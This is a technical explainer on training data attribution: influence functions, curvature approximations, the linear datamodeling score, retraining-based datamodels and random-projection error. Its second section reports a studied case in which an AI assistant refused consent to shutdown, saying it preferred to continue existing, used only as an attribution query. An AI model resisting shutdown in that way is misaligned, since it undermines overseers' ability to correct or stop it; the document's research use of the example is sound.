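# Random projection and model ensembles in training data attribution: what accuracy is given up for scale

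## What training data attribution estimates and how its accuracy is tested

Training data attribution scores every example in a model's training set by its effect on something the trained model does, such as a classification, the loss on one document, or a particular reply. The methods range from retraining the model thousands of times to computing the scores from a single trained network. Two techniques are common among the methods that need less computation. Random projection shortens each example's gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, and ensembles average outputs or scores over several models. Both change the scores, and whether the change matters depends on what the scores estimate and how they are tested.

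Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for the training examples that led an AI assistant to give a particular reply. A person had told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked for its consent to a shutdown, and the assistant refused, saying that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top-scoring passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were about Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics. For a model with 52 billion parameters, they included a science-fiction scene with the computer Hal and a story about a man who expects to die in a desert. The second list looks more sensible, but that is weak evidence that the attributions are accurate, and most of this section covers stronger evidence.

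### From leaving an example out to the influence function

An example is one item of training data, such as an image with its label or, for a language model, a stretch of text. The query is the output whose causes one wants to find, expressed as a single number that depends on the model's parameters θ. For the shutdown prompt, the query is the log-probability of the reply. Each score is for one example and one query, so every new query needs a new set of scores.

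The most direct way to get a score is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again on the rest, and recording how much the query output changes. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from this counterfactual but look for a way to avoid the retraining, because it takes one training run per example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, add that the result is highly sensitive to randomness in retraining and can miss the effects of groups of examples. Suppose a training set holds two copies of a document, and either copy is enough to teach the model a fact. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so both score zero, even though the model would not learn the fact if both were deleted.

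The influence function replaces the retraining with a derivative. At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of all n examples sum to zero. Take one example out, and the loss on the others has a slope of −g/n at the old parameters, where g is the gradient of the removed example's loss. The parameters now move downhill until the slope is zero again. How far they go depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian H (the matrix of its second derivatives) describes, and a single Newton step gives the displacement as H⁻¹g/n. Multiplying by g', the gradient of the query, turns the displacement into a change in the query output. Dropping the constant 1/n, and writing F for the curvature matrix and λ for a small constant whose purpose comes up below, the score is

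g'ᵀ (F + λI)⁻¹ g.

The training gradient g measures how strongly, and in which direction, the example pushes the parameters. It is large for examples that the model fits badly, which is why outliers can matter so much. The query gradient g' identifies the parameter changes that would affect the query. The inverse Hessian converts the push into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. The same push moves the parameters much less in directions that many examples constrain, because the loss curves steeply there.

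For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, and g and g' both equal (1, 1). The plain dot product is 1 + 1, so the two directions count equally. The influence function with λ = 0 gives 0.1 + 10, so nearly the whole score comes from the second direction, which the other data barely constrain.

Koh and Liang examined the effect of leaving out the inverse Hessian in a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, the estimate scored every training image with the same label as the test image as helpful, because pixel values are never negative and so neither are the dot products between images. That was wrong, since many of the harmful training images shared the test image's label.

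The meaning of a score's sign depends on the query. If the query is a loss, a positive score means that removing the example raises the loss, so the example helped. If the query is a log-probability, the same formula needs a minus sign for a positive score to mean that the example helped.

### Curvature matrices, damping and doing without them

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex in the parameters and that the parameters are exactly at its minimum, and neither holds for neural networks. Their Hessian can have zero eigenvalues, which make it impossible to invert, or negative ones, which make the Newton step move toward higher loss in the corresponding directions. The usual substitute is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of the parameters near their current values and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those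 outputs. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are.

The Fisher matrix is the average of ggᵀ, where each gradient g is computed using a label drawn from the model's own predictive distribution. For a softmax output with cross-entropy loss, as in ordinary language models, it equals the Gauss–Newton matrix. Computing the gradients with the training labels instead gives the empirical Fisher, a different matrix that Grosse and colleagues describe as having less favourable properties.

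Damping handles the eigenvalues that remain at or near zero by adding λ to the diagonal. This raises every eigenvalue by λ, so the inverse always exists, but it also changes the relative weight of the directions. In the toy case above, λ = 1 shrinks the contribution of the flat direction from 10 to about 0.91 and that of the steep direction only from 0.1 to about 0.09. The choice of λ therefore determines how much the flat directions count, and in a large network most directions may well be flat.

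Even a well-behaved curvature matrix is far too large to store. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse devised in 2015 for optimisation, approximates it by first treating the layers as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a linear layer, the weight gradient is the outer product of the input activations a and the gradient δ with respect to the layer's outputs. K-FAC assumes that a and δ are also independent, so the block becomes A ⊗ S, the Kronecker product of the second-moment matrices A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[δδᵀ]. Inverting the block then only requires inverting A and S. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the two factors together have about 10 million entries, compared with about 5.6 trillion in the exact block.

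EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S but replaces its eigenvalues with measured ones, computed by rotating the sampled gradients into the eigenvector basis and taking the mean square of each coordinate. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured value before inverting. The correction is useful in transformers, where a sequence's gradient is a sum over tokens that are not independent of one another. Grosse and colleagues fit A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measure the eigenvalues on the summed gradients. EK-FAC is still an approximation because it ignores correlations between the coordinates of the rotated gradients, and it depends on K-FAC's eigenvectors being roughly right.

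The other option is to drop curvature. Replacing F + λI with the identity leaves g'ᵀg, the dot product of two gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale both gradients to unit length first and call the method GradSim. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, also uses gradient dot products. The original version sums them over checkpoints saved during training, weighted by the learning rate. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) uses a simpler version, the unweighted dot product at the final checkpoint. A table of results may list either version as "TracIn", so readers should check which one was used.

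### What the formula approximates in a neural network

Koh and Liang found that predicted leave-one-out changes closely matched actual ones for logistic regression on handwritten digits. The match is often poor for neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits this discrepancy into five parts and measures each across classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling.

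Three of the five parts accounted for most of the discrepancy. The warm-start gap arises because retraining from a fresh initialisation can end in a different minimum from the one continued training would reach, and the formula only describes the neighbourhood of the current parameters. The proximity gap comes from damping, which is mathematically the same as penalising movement away from those parameters. The non-convergence gap comes from stopping training early, so much of the change in a leave-one-out run comes from training for longer. The other two parts, the error of the linear approximation and the error of the numerical solver, were at least an order of magnitude smaller for most networks.

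Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate estimate of what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the parameters would change if one removed an example's contribution while keeping the parameters, and the model's predictions on the training data, close to what they are now. It is useful for finding mislabelled examples, for instance. But it may differ from the effect of retraining without the example, so anyone who wants to predict what a retrained model will do has to retrain some models to check.

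### Why size is the obstacle

Heo and colleagues put the size of a single training example's gradient at 162 MB for GPT-2, in half precision and without the embeddings, and at 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. A full curvature matrix for the larger model would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and take up about 128 exabytes. K-FAC and EK-FAC make the matrix manageable, but they don't reduce the storage needed for the gradients, one for each training example.

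One can recompute the training gradients for each query. One applies the inverse once, to the query gradient, and then takes one dot product per training example. Grosse and colleagues did this and noted that running over a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining for each new query. To reduce the computation, they scored many queries in one pass, or scored only the 10,000 sequences with the most keyword overlap with the query. They acknowledge that the keyword filter biases the results considerably.

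One can instead save the gradients and reuse them, since they do not depend on the query. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) divides WikiText-2, a small corpus by current standards, into 4,656 training chunks. Each chunk's gradient takes 162 MB, so storing them all would take about 750 GB. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gradients of a million examples would take 16 petabytes. A gradient store of any useful size therefore has to hold compressed gradients. Random projection can compress them, which raises the question of how much worse the scores become.

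### The linear datamodeling score

Testing the accuracy of an attribution method requires a measure of quality. Inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye is subjective, and counting how many deliberately mislabelled examples a method finds tests only one application. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed the now-standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), alongside their own attribution method based on projected gradients. The LDS measures how well attribution scores predict the effect of changing the training set.

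Draw M random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training set, each containing a fraction α of its n examples. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query, f(S_j). The attribution method's prediction for the same subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. Then

LDS = ρ( {f(S_j)}, {Σ_{i ∈ S_j} τᵢ} ),  j = 1, …, M,

where τᵢ is the score of example i and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, the correlation between the two lists after replacing each value by its rank. The figure that papers report is the average over many queries.

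Take four training examples with scores 4, 1, 0 and −2, and let α be one half. There are six subsets of two.

| Subset | Predicted sum | Observed output | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 4 | 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 4 | −1 | 0.1 | 5 | 6 |
| 3, 4 | −2 | 0.3 | 6 | 5 |

Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4, and Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6·4/(6·35) ≈ 0.89. The scores and the outputs are on quite different scales, but this doesn't affect the result because the formula uses only their order. For the same reason, a high LDS doesn't guarantee that a predicted change is the right size.

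Real evaluations cannot use every subset, but Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 trained models are usually enough for a stable average. The definition also suggests a direct but computationally intensive attribution method, which is to fit the scores to the retraining outcomes themselves. Scores found this way are called datamodels.

An LDS value depends partly on things that have little to do with the quality of the attribution method. One is that the prediction is a sum of individual scores. In the case of the duplicated document, the model learns the fact if the subset contains at least one copy, and does not if it contains neither. No two individual scores can be added to reproduce that pattern. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that summing individual scores can discard joint effects that a nonlinear model of the subsets retains. Its experiments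 are small (eight or twelve groups of training data, the latter with two random seeds), but the mathematical point does not depend on them. Quite different patterns of interaction can lead to the same individual scores, and LDS cannot distinguish between them.

The choice of α also matters, at least in principle. With α at one half, every subset lacks half the data, a much larger change than the infinitesimal reweighting from which the influence function is derived. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that removing a group can shift the parameters so far that the first-order approximation becomes inaccurate. An α close to 1 would reduce this error, but the subsets would then differ less from each other, and random variation between training runs would obscure more of the effect being measured.

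Two models trained on the same subset give different outputs if their initialisation or data order differs. This seed noise is unrelated to the attribution scores, so it adds variance to the observed outputs and can seriously lower their correlation with the predictions. Vary and colleagues show that it multiplies the Pearson correlation by 1/√(1 + r/R), where r is the ratio of the noise variance to the variance caused by the choice of subset, and R is the number of models averaged per subset. Under a Gaussian approximation, which held well in their tests, the rank correlation shrinks in much the same way.

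They estimate a median r of 3.43 for a small image classifier (ResNet-9) trained on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI, a question-answering dataset. If a method's correlation with the noise-free outputs were 0.50, its measured correlation on CIFAR-10 would be about 0.24 with one model per subset, 0.39 with the customary five, and 0.46 with twenty. The same scores on the same images could therefore look mediocre or decent depending on how many models the evaluator trained. On QNLI, the measured correlation would be 0.46 with a single model per subset.

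Vary and colleagues also propose correcting for the noise by estimating its variance from as few as two models per subset and subtracting it. They correct a smaller bias too, which makes the rank correlation too low on average when there are few subsets. Under their Gaussian approximation, a true correlation of 0.50 would average about 0.41 with four subsets, but the shortfall is below 0.005 with a hundred.

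Protocols differ on most of these choices. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses 100 half-size subsets in general and 64 for diffusion models. Vary and colleagues trained 40 models on each of 300 subsets for CIFAR-10, or 12,000 training runs. *Tensor Network Datamodels* draws subsets of groups rather than of single examples. An LDS of 0.4 in one paper and 0.3 in another is therefore very weak evidence that the first method is better. Scores can be compared safely when methods share the subsets, the retrained models and the queries, which in practice mostly happens within one paper's table.

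### Retraining accuracy and fidelity

LDS measures retraining accuracy, meaning how well the scores predict the effect of changing the training data and retraining. Deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining is a blunter test of the same thing. Heo and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 by removing between 50 and 300 examples, retraining with five seeds, and recording how much the model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next token) rose on the queries.

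Repeating this many times is impractical for a model with tens of billions of parameters. For large models, researchers usually measure fidelity instead, meaning how closely the compressed scores match the uncompressed ones. Heo and colleagues measured fidelity on language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 candidate examples and 100 queries, with uncompressed EK-FAC scores as the reference.

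A compressed score's agreement with the original and its LDS can move in opposite directions. Suppose that compression swaps the two middle scores in the four-example case, turning (4, 1, 0, −2) into (4, 0, 1, −2). The rank correlation with the original scores is then only 0.8, yet the new sums put all six subsets in exactly the observed order, and LDS rises from 0.89 to 1. Such improvements are presumably rare, but whenever the original scores predict retraining badly, compressed scores that match them perfectly do too.

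Heo and colleagues checked how well fidelity can stand in for accuracy using GPT-2, where they could measure both. Across 28 configurations (25 compressed and 3 uncompressed), the rank correlation between LDS and agreement with EK-FAC was 0.95 when they scored agreement on the top 20 examples and 0.84 when they scored it on the whole ranking. This is good support for using fidelity to rank compression methods, at least for this model and dataset. It is weaker support for doing so on a model hundreds of times larger, because the case for using EK-FAC as the reference rests on its good results in the GPT-2 retraining test, and no comparable test exists for the 32-billion-parameter model.

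## Estimating influence by retraining on random subsets

The retraining runs used for an LDS test can also produce influence scores. One trains many models on random subsets of the data, then compares the outputs of models trained with a given example to the outputs of models trained without it. This uses no gradients or curvature matrix, so it avoids the approximations used in influence functions, but it requires many training runs.

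### The difference in means

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) wanted to know which training images a classifier memorises and which test images benefit from this. They define influence as how much adding one training image to the rest of the training set changes the probability of classifying a test image correctly. Estimating influence with a standard deviation of 0.1 by leave-one-out retraining takes on the order of 100 runs per training image, or about five million runs for 50,000 images.

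Their alternative is to train M models on random subsets, each containing a fraction α of the data. The score of example i, often called its empirical influence, is then

τᵢ = (share of models with i that are correct) − (share of models without i that are correct).

For any training example, each model was either trained on it or not, so a single pool of models is enough to estimate the influence of every example on any number of queries.

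The result differs from the leave-one-out effect. In the earlier example of the duplicated document, a model trained with the first copy always learns the fact in it, and a model trained without that copy still learns the fact with probability α, because the second copy may be in the subset. Each copy therefore scores 1 − α, while its leave-one-out score is zero. The two measures converge as α approaches 1, but then hardly any models lack a given example. Feldman and Zhang used 70% subsets as a compromise.

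One experiment used 4,000 models trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It selected 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by an estimated 0.15 or more. Removing the training images in these pairs and retraining lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%, so the estimates had picked out real effects. In a separate check, the lists of pairs from two independent pools of 2,000 models overlapped by about 82%. The lists agreed less at thresholds around 0.1, mostly because, among millions of candidate pairs, many with small true effects will look large by luck.

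### How many models an effect needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the query output across models trained on random halves of the data. It includes both seed noise and the effects of all the other examples. With M models, M/2 contain example i and M/2 do not. The mean output of each group has variance σ²/(M/2) = 2σ²/M. The difference between the two means has variance 4σ²/M, so its standard error is 2σ/√M. Seeing an effect of size δσ at two standard errors requires 4σ/√M = δσ, or

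M = 16/δ².

An effect of 0.1σ needs 1,600 models, and an effect of 0.01σ needs 160,000.

In a large dataset, a typical example cannot have an effect as large as 0.01σ. If each example is included independently with probability one half, an example that shifts the mean output by d contributes d²/4 to the output's variance. These contributions cannot add up to more than the total variance, σ², so the root-mean-square effect of n examples is at most 2σ/√n. For 50,000 training images, that is about 0.009σ. A few thousand models are enough to find the exceptional pairs that Feldman and Zhang were looking for, but not to measure the effect of a typical image.

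### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treat the same kind of data as a regression problem. Each trained model supplies one observation, consisting of a list of n zeros and ones that records which examples it saw, and its output on the query. They fit a weight θᵢ for each example and a constant θ₀ by minimising

(1/M) Σⱼ ( f(Sⱼ) − θ₀ − Σ_{i ∈ Sⱼ} θᵢ )² + γ Σᵢ |θᵢ|.

The second term is the LASSO penalty, which sets small weights to exactly zero, and γ controls its strength. For the output, they use the margin, which is the classifier's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. Unlike a record of whether the model was right or wrong, the margin also reflects how confident it was.

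Without the penalty, this is almost the same estimator as the difference in means. In random halves of a large dataset, the presence of one example reveals next to nothing about the presence of another, so the regression has little to disentangle. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the least-squares weights converge to the differences in means as M grows, up to a constant factor that depends on how one codes presence and absence. The practical gap between the methods is still large, as their comparison on CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images, ten classes) makes clear:

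| Estimator | Models | Output | Rank correlation with retrained outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 25,000 | Correct or not | 0.028 |
| Difference in means | 100,000 | Correct or not | 0.053 |
| Difference in means | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 |
| LASSO | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 |

The penalty helps because errors in the individual weights add up. Each difference in means has a standard error of 2σ/√M, and a prediction for a new subset sums thousands of them. Across random halves of the training set, these errors add nσ²/M to the variance of the predictions. With 50,000 examples and 100,000 models, that is half the variance of the output. The penalty removes much of this added variance by setting to zero the weights that noise could explain. Ilyas and colleagues found that an unpenalised fit to 300,000 models predicted worse than a well-penalised fit to 10,000.

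The correlation of 0.320 is much lower than the same work's headline result, a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and actual margins, but the two are measured differently. The higher figure pools many test images, some of which are easier than others whatever the subset, and compares the predictions with margins averaged over 100 models per subset. The lower figure is computed for each test image separately and then averaged, and it apparently uses single training runs, which seed noise affects heavily. If Vary and colleagues' noise ratio of 3.43 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 applies here, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of at most about 0.48 with single runs. The 0.320 would then correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.67 with noise-free outputs.

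For their main results, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, enough to detect an effect of about 0.007σ at two standard errors. They trained another 1.5 million on 10% subsets. This was feasible because each half-data model took 17 seconds to train on one A100 GPU, so all 300,000 took about 59 GPU-days. For a network that takes one GPU-day to train, the same number of runs would take more than 800 GPU-years.

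### In what sense datamodels are an oracle

Park and colleagues describe datamodels as an "oracle" for data attribution because the regression fits the scores to almost exactly the outputs that LDS tests, those of models retrained on random subsets. With unlimited models, no other additive scores could have a lower squared error on such subsets, and the rank correlation should also be near its maximum. Park and colleagues say that accurate fits may take tens or hundreds of thousands of models, and that TRAK can match datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

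With too few models, then, a datamodel can lose to a cheaper method on the very quantity it was fitted to. More models won't help where effects do not add up. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, characterise the fitted weights exactly by expanding the output into Fourier terms, which belong to single examples, pairs, triples and so on. For the duplicated document, let z₁ and z₂ be +1 when a copy is present and −1 when it is absent, and let the output be 1 if the model learns the fact and 0 if not. Then

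f = 3/4 + z₁/4 + z₂/4 − z₁z₂/4.

If each copy is present with probability one half, the three varying terms contribute equally to the variance. A linear datamodel can capture the first two but not the product, so it misses a third of the variance however many models one trains. Saunshi and colleagues also give a way to estimate this residual error without fitting the datamodel, so a practitioner could judge in advance whether additive scores are worth the effort.

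The third weakness is that the scores depend on the subset size. Each copy of the document scores 1 − α, so the predicted effect of deleting both is 2(1 − α). The true effect of deleting both from the full training set is 1. Datamodels fitted at α = 0.1 predict 1.8, those fitted at 0.9 predict 0.2, and only those fitted at 0.5 predict the correct value. Ilyas and colleagues make the same point with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. When nearly all the training data is present, enough similar planes always remain that no single one seems to matter. Small subsets sometimes leave out the whole group, so the datamodel spreads the group's effect across its members. An unusual test image that depends on two or three training images needs large subsets.

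On CIFAR-10, changing the subset size reduced the accuracy of datamodels only modestly. Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels fitted on random halves of the training set to predict the effect of removing between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full set. Predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98, though this figure again pools test images and removal sizes. Removing up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the data, left more variation unexplained, but the correlation stayed high. Datamodels also found much smaller groups of training images whose removal causes a misclassification. For 20% of test images, removing 40 training images was enough, while the best of the baselines, which included TracIn and last-layer influence functions, needed more than 600.

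### Using sparsity to train fewer models

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses more than one subset size. In one experiment, 50 CIFAR-10 images contained a planted trigger that made the classifier give a wrong label. Randomly removing up to half of the data did not affect the attack, so every leave-one-out effect was close to zero. The output changed only when the model was trained on smaller subsets, and nobody could have known the right size beforehand.

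They therefore draw a new inclusion probability p for each subset and average an example's effect over the subsets. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, this average marginal effect equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each copy of the duplicated document gets a score of one half, and the two scores add up to the true joint effect.

When p varies, the presence of one example predicts the presence of others, because large subsets contain most examples and small ones contain few. This correlation is a problem for the regression. Lin and colleagues remove it by coding a present example as 1/p and an absent one as −1/(1 − p), up to a common constant, so that each example's code averages to zero at any given p.

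Fewer models are needed if we assume that only k of the n examples matter. LASSO can then recover the effects from a number of models proportional to k log n, and with M models its error shrinks like √(k log n / M). The dependence on n is weak because the regression only has to separate the real effects from the largest spurious one, and the largest of n random errors grows very slowly with n.

With about 12,500 models trained from scratch, 97% of the images the method flagged were planted, but it found only 54% of the 50 planted images among 50,000. Fine-tuning the full model on each subset took less compute per run, and with about 18,700 such models the method found 87%. The attack suits the assumption unusually well, since the experimenters chose k and gave each planted image a strong common effect. Ordinary predictions can depend on many more examples. Ilyas and colleagues estimate that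 about half of CIFAR-10 test images stay correctly classified until more than 250 well-chosen training images are removed. At the ratio of models to k used in the 12,500-model run, k = 250 would require about 62,000 models.

Grouping the data further reduces the number of models needed. Lin and colleagues divided 300,000 product reviewers into 300 groups, sampled groups and then reviewers within them, and looked for individual reviewers only in the influential groups. With 1,500 models, the method detected 60% of the planted reviewers with almost no false alarms, while the ungrouped method detected none.

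### Retraining smaller models instead

One can also speed up each run, but some shortcuts remove the effect one wants to measure. Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a network on top of features learned from the full dataset, which was 720 times faster. The number of training images with a memorisation score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38, because the features had already been learned from the examples that the subsets were supposed to leave out.

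Retraining the whole of a different network works better. Feldman and Zhang got similar scores from architectures of similar accuracy, and datamodels fitted to ResNet-9 still predicted how the larger ResNet-18 would respond to removing training examples, though somewhat less accurately. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested much larger differences in model size. They trained language models of 40 to 760 million parameters on each of ten data distributions, such as Wikipedia or a filtered selection of web text. They then correlated the small models' losses with those of the 760-million-parameter model across the ten distributions.

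The correlations were generally high on six test sets, even for models of 57 million parameters trained with 175 times less compute. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, small models' losses correlated with the large model's even when the small models did no better than guessing. Transfer was weaker on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA, most clearly for the 40-million-parameter models, which used 370 times less compute. The results also varied by test item, with most HellaSwag items transferring well and SQuAD items transferring less reliably.

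Replacing a whole training distribution is a much larger change than dropping one document, and ten distributions give only ten points per correlation. Khaddaj and colleagues also tested scores for single examples, in image classifiers. On ImageNet, LDS against the largest model fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from models up to 1,000 times smaller. But they computed those scores with TRAK, so this does not show that scores from retraining transfer equally well. They also caution that more accurate scores might behave differently, since an LDS of 0.21 leaves most of the variation unexplained. In a third experiment, they used small language models to choose training data for the 760-million-parameter model. These choices beat random selection at every size, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

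Even where transfer is good, estimating single-example scores with small models takes a lot of compute. Each run uses 175 times less compute than training the 760-million-parameter model, but detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations takes 160,000 runs, which together use as much compute as training the larger model about 900 times. Detecting a data source that shifts the output by half a standard deviation takes only 64 runs, which together use less than half the compute of one full-size run.

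## What random projection preserves and what it loses

Gradient-based methods avoid the retraining, but they must compress gradients to store them for reuse. Random projection compresses each gradient g by multiplying it by a matrix P with only m rows. The entries of P are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/m, for example +1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. P does not depend on the data, so one can project each gradient as soon as it is computed and then discard the original.

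Projection adds noise to the dot products between gradients that is easy to predict. It also changes the curvature matrix that the influence function inverts. The error from that change can be far larger, and averaging over more random projections never removes all of it.

### The noise in a dot product

The usual justification for random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about distances between points. Tadić, Becker and Neville (2025), in *Node Similarities Under Random Projections*, give a version with explicit constants. Take k vectors, an error ε and a failure probability δ, both between 0 and 1. If

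m ≥ (4/ε²) ln(k²/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the projection multiplies every squared distance between two of the vectors by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

For a million vectors, an error of 10% and a failure probability of 1%, this gives m ≈ 12,900. Doubling the number of vectors adds only about 550 dimensions. The original dimension of the vectors does not appear in the formula, so the same m works for GPT-2 and for a model with 8 billion parameters.

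Attribution scores use dot products rather than distances. Each row of P provides an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the dot product between two vectors x and y, and the projection in effect averages m of these estimates. Tadić and colleagues show that for large m the result is approximately Gaussian, with mean x·y and variance

( ‖x‖²‖y‖² + (x·y)² ) / m.

For two nearly orthogonal unit vectors projected to m dimensions, the estimated inner product has a variance of about 1/m and a typical error of about 1/√m. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many dimensions.

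The error also grows with the lengths of the vectors, even if their dot product is zero. With m = 4,096 and a query gradient of length 1, an orthogonal training gradient of length 100 has a true dot product of 0 with the query, but the projected value will typically be off by about 1.6. That error is larger than the true dot product of 0.5 for a training gradient of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 to the query. Training examples with unusually long gradients can therefore rank at the top because of noise alone.

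Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the projected vectors solves this problem. If c is the true cosine, the projected cosine has variance (1 − c²)²/m, which doesn't depend on the original lengths and shrinks to zero as c approaches 1. At c = 0.9 and m = 4,096, the typical error is 0.003, compared with 0.021 for the plain dot product of two unit vectors. Scores for near-duplicates of the query therefore stay very accurate. Tadić and colleagues recommend the cosine for ranking nodes in large graphs, but the formulas hold for any vectors.

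### Finding one related example among a million

An error of 0.016 is small for a single comparison. At m = 4,096, a training gradient with a true cosine of 0.05 to the query is 3.2 standard errors above zero, so one would rarely mistake it for an unrelated gradient. But attribution usually involves picking the top few examples from a very large set, where the largest errors matter more than the typical one.

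Suppose that the training gradients all have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, and that one has a cosine of 0.05 to the query while a million others have a cosine of zero. The largest of N independent noise values from projection to m dimensions is about √(2 ln N / m), a slight overestimate. For a million values and m = 4,096, this is about 0.08, which is larger than the true cosine of 0.05, so the highest-ranked example will almost certainly be an unrelated one.

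Tadić and colleagues also derive the exact probability that a Gaussian projection reverses the order of two candidates. It depends on m and on the cosine between the query and the difference of the two candidate vectors, which here is 0.05/√2 ≈ 0.035. At m = 4,096, each unrelated example has a 1.2% chance of outranking the related one, so out of a million unrelated examples, about 12,000 rank above it on average.

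| m | Typical noise | Largest of a million noise values | Average number of unrelated examples ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 12,000 |
| 11,000 | 0.0095 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 21,000 | 0.0069 | 0.036 | fewer than 1 |

At m = 11,000, the largest noise value is about as big as the true cosine. The related example usually ranks at or near the top, and the average of 100 comes mostly from occasional projections in which its own noise is strongly negative. Ranking it first reliably takes about 21,000 dimensions, where the true cosine exceeds the largest noise value by two standard errors.

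Groups of examples are much easier to detect than single examples. If a hundred training gradients each have a cosine of 0.05 with the query gradient, their dot products add up to 5, while the noise in the sum is only about 0.2. A projection that is too small to find one document may therefore be adequate for comparing data sources. Real gradients also overlap, so their noise values are correlated and the largest noise value tends to be smaller than in this example.

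### Inverting a projected matrix

The influence function also needs the inverse of the curvature matrix. After projection, the score becomes

(Pg')ᵀ (PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (Pg).

The matrix PFPᵀ is m × m, so it is easy to invert if m is a few thousand. The idea goes back to *Influence Sketching* (Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to Cook's distance, a classical measure of how far a regression's coefficients move when a sample is deleted. Cook's distance multiplies a sample's squared residual by h/(1 − h), where the leverage h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x measures how unusual the sample's features x are in the dataset X. Leverage has the same form as an undamped influence score, with features in place of gradients.

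Wojnowicz and colleagues projected 98,450 features down to 5,000 and, in about an hour and a half, scored 2.3 million executable files used to train a malware detector for influence. Deleting the top-scoring 10% and retraining lowered the detector's accuracy from 99.47% to 90.24%, while deleting a random 10% left it at 99.45%, so the method had found influential files.

They justified the projection in two ways, which require very different values of m. The first was the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which needs m to grow only with the logarithm of the number of samples. The second was that projected data span nearly the same space as the original data once m reaches the numerical rank, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary appreciably. Only the rank argument applies to the inverse, because the lemma guarantees that distances between vectors are approximately preserved, but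 the projection also changes the matrix being inverted.

Two runs of the method with independent projections produced scores that correlated at 0.9995. This rules out much random noise but not an error that both runs share. For example, projection could have shrunk the average leverage by a factor of nearly twenty in both runs without lowering the correlation between them. The leverages in a dataset add up to its rank, which could have been as high as 98,450 before projection but is at most 5,000 after it.

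In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked out when projection preserves the inverse. Their condition depends on the range of F, the set of all vectors that F can produce. If F is the empirical Fisher, these are all the linear combinations of the training gradients. Without damping, the projected score equals the true score for every pair of gradients in the range if and only if P is injective on that range, meaning that it never sends two different vectors in the range to the same point. This requires m to be at least the rank of F.

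If P is injective on the range of the curvature matrix, the projected scores are exact. Individual dot products are still noisy, but the projection distorts the gradients and the curvature matrix in the same way, and the inverse cancels the distortion. If P is not injective on that range, it maps some nonzero gradient in the range to zero. That gradient's projected score with itself is zero while its true score is positive, so no guarantee of the form "within x% of the true score" can hold for all gradients.

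In networks with more parameters than training examples, the rank of F is often close to the number of examples. A corpus of a million documents would then need an m of about a million, which would mean inverting a matrix with a million rows.

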